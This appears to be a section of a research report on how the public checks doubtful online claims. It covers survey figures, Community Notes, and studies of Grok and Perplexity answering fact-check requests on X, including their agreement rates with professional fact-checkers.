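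In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced plans to end its third-party fact-checking programme and rely on notes written by users, as X does. By June, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) described the company as rolling back its earlier moderation in favour of such notes. Meta was replacing professional fact-checkers with volunteers, not a detector, so the decision is little evidence of whether detectors work. The wider trend does involve AI, because social media companies have moved away from human fact-checkers and embedded chatbots in their platforms, according to *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026).

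Volunteers on X write and rate Community Notes, and a program combines the ratings to decide which notes to display. AI can now write notes too. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI writer on the live platform for three months. The model was instructed to check whether a post was satire, search the web and X for evidence, and return an empty result if it found too little. This arrangement is cautious because the model's notes still depend on the raters' judgment.

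Few of the posts that people doubt get notes. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. (This is Patrick Warren, not Greta Warren of the interviews.) Only 3.3% had a displayed note. Those notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which usually replied within about a minute.

### Where the public checks

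The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2025, an international survey, asked people where they would usually go to check important online news they suspected was false. They could choose several answers.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A news source they trust | 38% |
| An official source | 35% |
| A search engine | 33% |
| A fact-checking website | 25% |
| Social media | 14% |
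| An AI chatbot | 9% |
| Don't know | 13% |

The top three figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2025). The middle two come from reports by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, and Press Gazette, which both also give the figure for chatbots. The figures measure intentions rather than observed behaviour. The Reuters Institute's chapter on these results, *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, notes that very few people routinely use fact-checking websites, even though a quarter of people named them. The published results do not count browser extensions or website ratings separately, so they can't show how many people use tools designed to judge credibility.

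The 9% for chatbots is probably out of date. Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok under a post and get a public reply. Indicator reports that "is this true" was the most common message to Grok over the next six months. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

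People have kept asking Grok to fact-check posts. Wack and Warren's 10% sample from January and February 2026 contains 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day. Their search covered only four phrases, such as "is this true" and "fact-check this", so the real number was probably higher. But about a quarter of the requests were rhetorical or contained no question, since some people tag Grok to mock the post's author.

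Fact-checking is also only a small part of what people do with Grok. Renault and colleagues put fact-checking requests at 7.6% of interactions with the two chatbots. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports 17.8% in a multilingual sample of 169,137 exchanges. The two studies defined and counted requests differently, so the gap does not show a trend.

Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of users invoked Grok only once, and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". The figure probably overstates one-time use, because the researchers had only a sample of Grok's replies, not each user's full history. If the sample contained 2% of all replies, 91% of the sampled users who had tagged Grok ten times would appear in it exactly once. This problem does not affect the finding that most replies reach only a small audience.

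### How accurate the chatbots are

Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite and which used 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

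An agreement rate near 58% doesn't mean that Grok is wrong 42% of the time, because posts that people argue about are hard to rate and professionals disagree nearly as often. But on 13.6% of the posts that both chatbots rated, one called the post true and the other called it false. At least one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate across all the posts they both rated was at least 6.8%.

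Tests with preselected questions give a wide range of results:

- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims then spreading online. They repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.
- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well.
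- Stanford HAI, a research institute, put 2,100 questions about the day's news to six chatbots in February 2026. Many scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, but accuracy was lower in Hindi and fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise.

The last result matters most for fact-checking because someone who has just read a false post is likely to ask a question that assumes the post is true. A chatbot's high score on questions without false assumptions could therefore overstate how well it corrects misinformation.

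Researchers can also struggle to tell whether they are testing the same system the public uses. Full Fact found chatbots repeating misinformation, but it tested them through an interface for programmers and could not tell which versions people were using in their apps. Renault and colleagues found that the versions of Grok available through such an interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot on X did.

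### Do the three limits explain low public use?

Denaux and Gomez-Perez argued in 2020 that detectors that are tied to one domain, hard to interpret and not machine readable could serve only a few experts. A direct test would compare how much people use similar tools that differ in only one of those limits, and none of the studies above does this. The best indirect evidence is Grok, which many people use even though it has some of the same faults.

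#### Failure outside familiar domains

Professional fact-checkers used a tool when it worked in their own setting. They told Warren and colleagues that tools failed on languages other than English and on African accents, and that ChatGPT gave wrong answers about Ukrainian public figures. An Argentine fact-checker, however, was happy with a transcription tool made in Argentina.

There is no such evidence for the public. Readers rarely learn that a verdict was wrong, so poor accuracy may not discourage use. Thousands of people a day ask Grok for verdicts, although it disagrees with fact-checkers on about two posts in five. Poor transfer could still keep the public from using detectors if it stops platforms from offering them. The former Twitter executive's comment supports that explanation.

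#### Missing reasons

Several fact-checkers said that verdict tools seemed unreliable because they lacked explanations, although they were happy to use claim-finding tools without any. Members of the public seem less demanding. They kept asking Grok questions even though only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren studied named or linked to a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no support. This does not show that people would accept a bare label and score such as "fake, 0.88", because a reply in ordinary sentences may feel like an explanation even when nobody could check it.

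#### Output that other programs can't use

No fact-checker or reader in these studies reports giving up a tool because of its data format. But they would not notice the problem, since they would never see a verdict that their browser or news app could not display. A shared format also does not guarantee that people will use the verdicts. Google said it retired its display of ClaimReview verdicts because few people used it.

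Community Notes show that a platform's rules can matter more than the format of the information in determining what the public sees. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts in Wack and Warren's sample were not misleading. These notes were in a public, structured dataset, and raters marked them "helpful" more often than critical notes. X displayed none of them because its rules allow only notes that call a post misleading.

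### Other explanations

Poor distribution is the best-supported explanation for what keeps the public from using these systems. To use a fact-checking website, a reader has to leave the post, find the site and hope that someone has checked the claim, whereas Grok answers under the post. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a co-author of the Digital News Report, says in the institute's podcast that it is very hard to match a fact-check with the people who saw the false claim. However, Grok also answers almost any question, in prose and within a minute, so we can't tell how much of its popularity comes from where it appears.

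Cost clearly affects professionals. Four of the ten fact-checkers described it as an obstacle, and the Nigerian journalist's organisation could not afford the full version of tools for monitoring debates. Cost explains less about why the public doesn't use these systems, since fact-checking websites are generally free and still have small audiences. Grok's replies were open to all users when Wack and Warren collected their data. X has since limited them to paying subscribers at busy times, which could test how much price matters.

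Distrust of fact-checkers seems to influence which checker people choose more than whether they check. In the Reuters Institute survey, people on the political right were less likely to name fact-checking websites, official sources or Wikipedia. Yet people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of people who asked Perplexity. Both chatbots were on X, so the platform's overall political balance can't explain both patterns.

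The 1.67 million requests suggest that many people are interested, as does the finding that more than half of survey respondents worry about what is real online. Interest is uneven, though. Among people who could not place themselves politically, 29% did not know how they would check a doubtful story. People with little formal education were also less likely to name news media, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers.

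Existing services may also not check the kinds of claims people ask about. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of claims in a large collection of professional fact-checks were rated true. Someone who doubts an accurate post will therefore rarely find a fact-check that confirms it. The 51.4% depends on Grok's judgement, but in a sample of posts, Perplexity's verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, found 74% of the claims it checked to be true, so the 8% probably reflects how fact-checkers choose claims.

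### Which limits chatbots ease

General chatbots ease the domain problem most because they do not depend on one labelled collection, and those that search the web can find evidence about events after their training. The weaker results in Hindi show that the problem remains. Breaking news is also difficult because reliable evidence may not exist yet when people start asking. DFRLab found that Grok struggled in June 2025, when false footage and recycled images of the war between Israel and Iran were spreading.

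Chatbots partly make up for detectors' failure to give reasons. A user can ask a chatbot a follow-up question or request sources, which a detector's label doesn't allow, but most of Grok's answers did not include a source the reader could open. Better evidence can also improve a chatbot's verdict, as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports from a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked.

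The output is still not machine readable. To count Grok's verdicts, Wack and Warren had to use another language model, Claude, to sort the replies into "true", "false", "mixed" and "declined". On 100 replies, Claude agreed with each of two human coders 74% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 84% of the time. When Claude and a human both read a reply as a clear "true" or "false", they agreed in at least 96% of cases. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether Grok had given a clear verdict or a mixed one. A separate field for the rating would have settled them.
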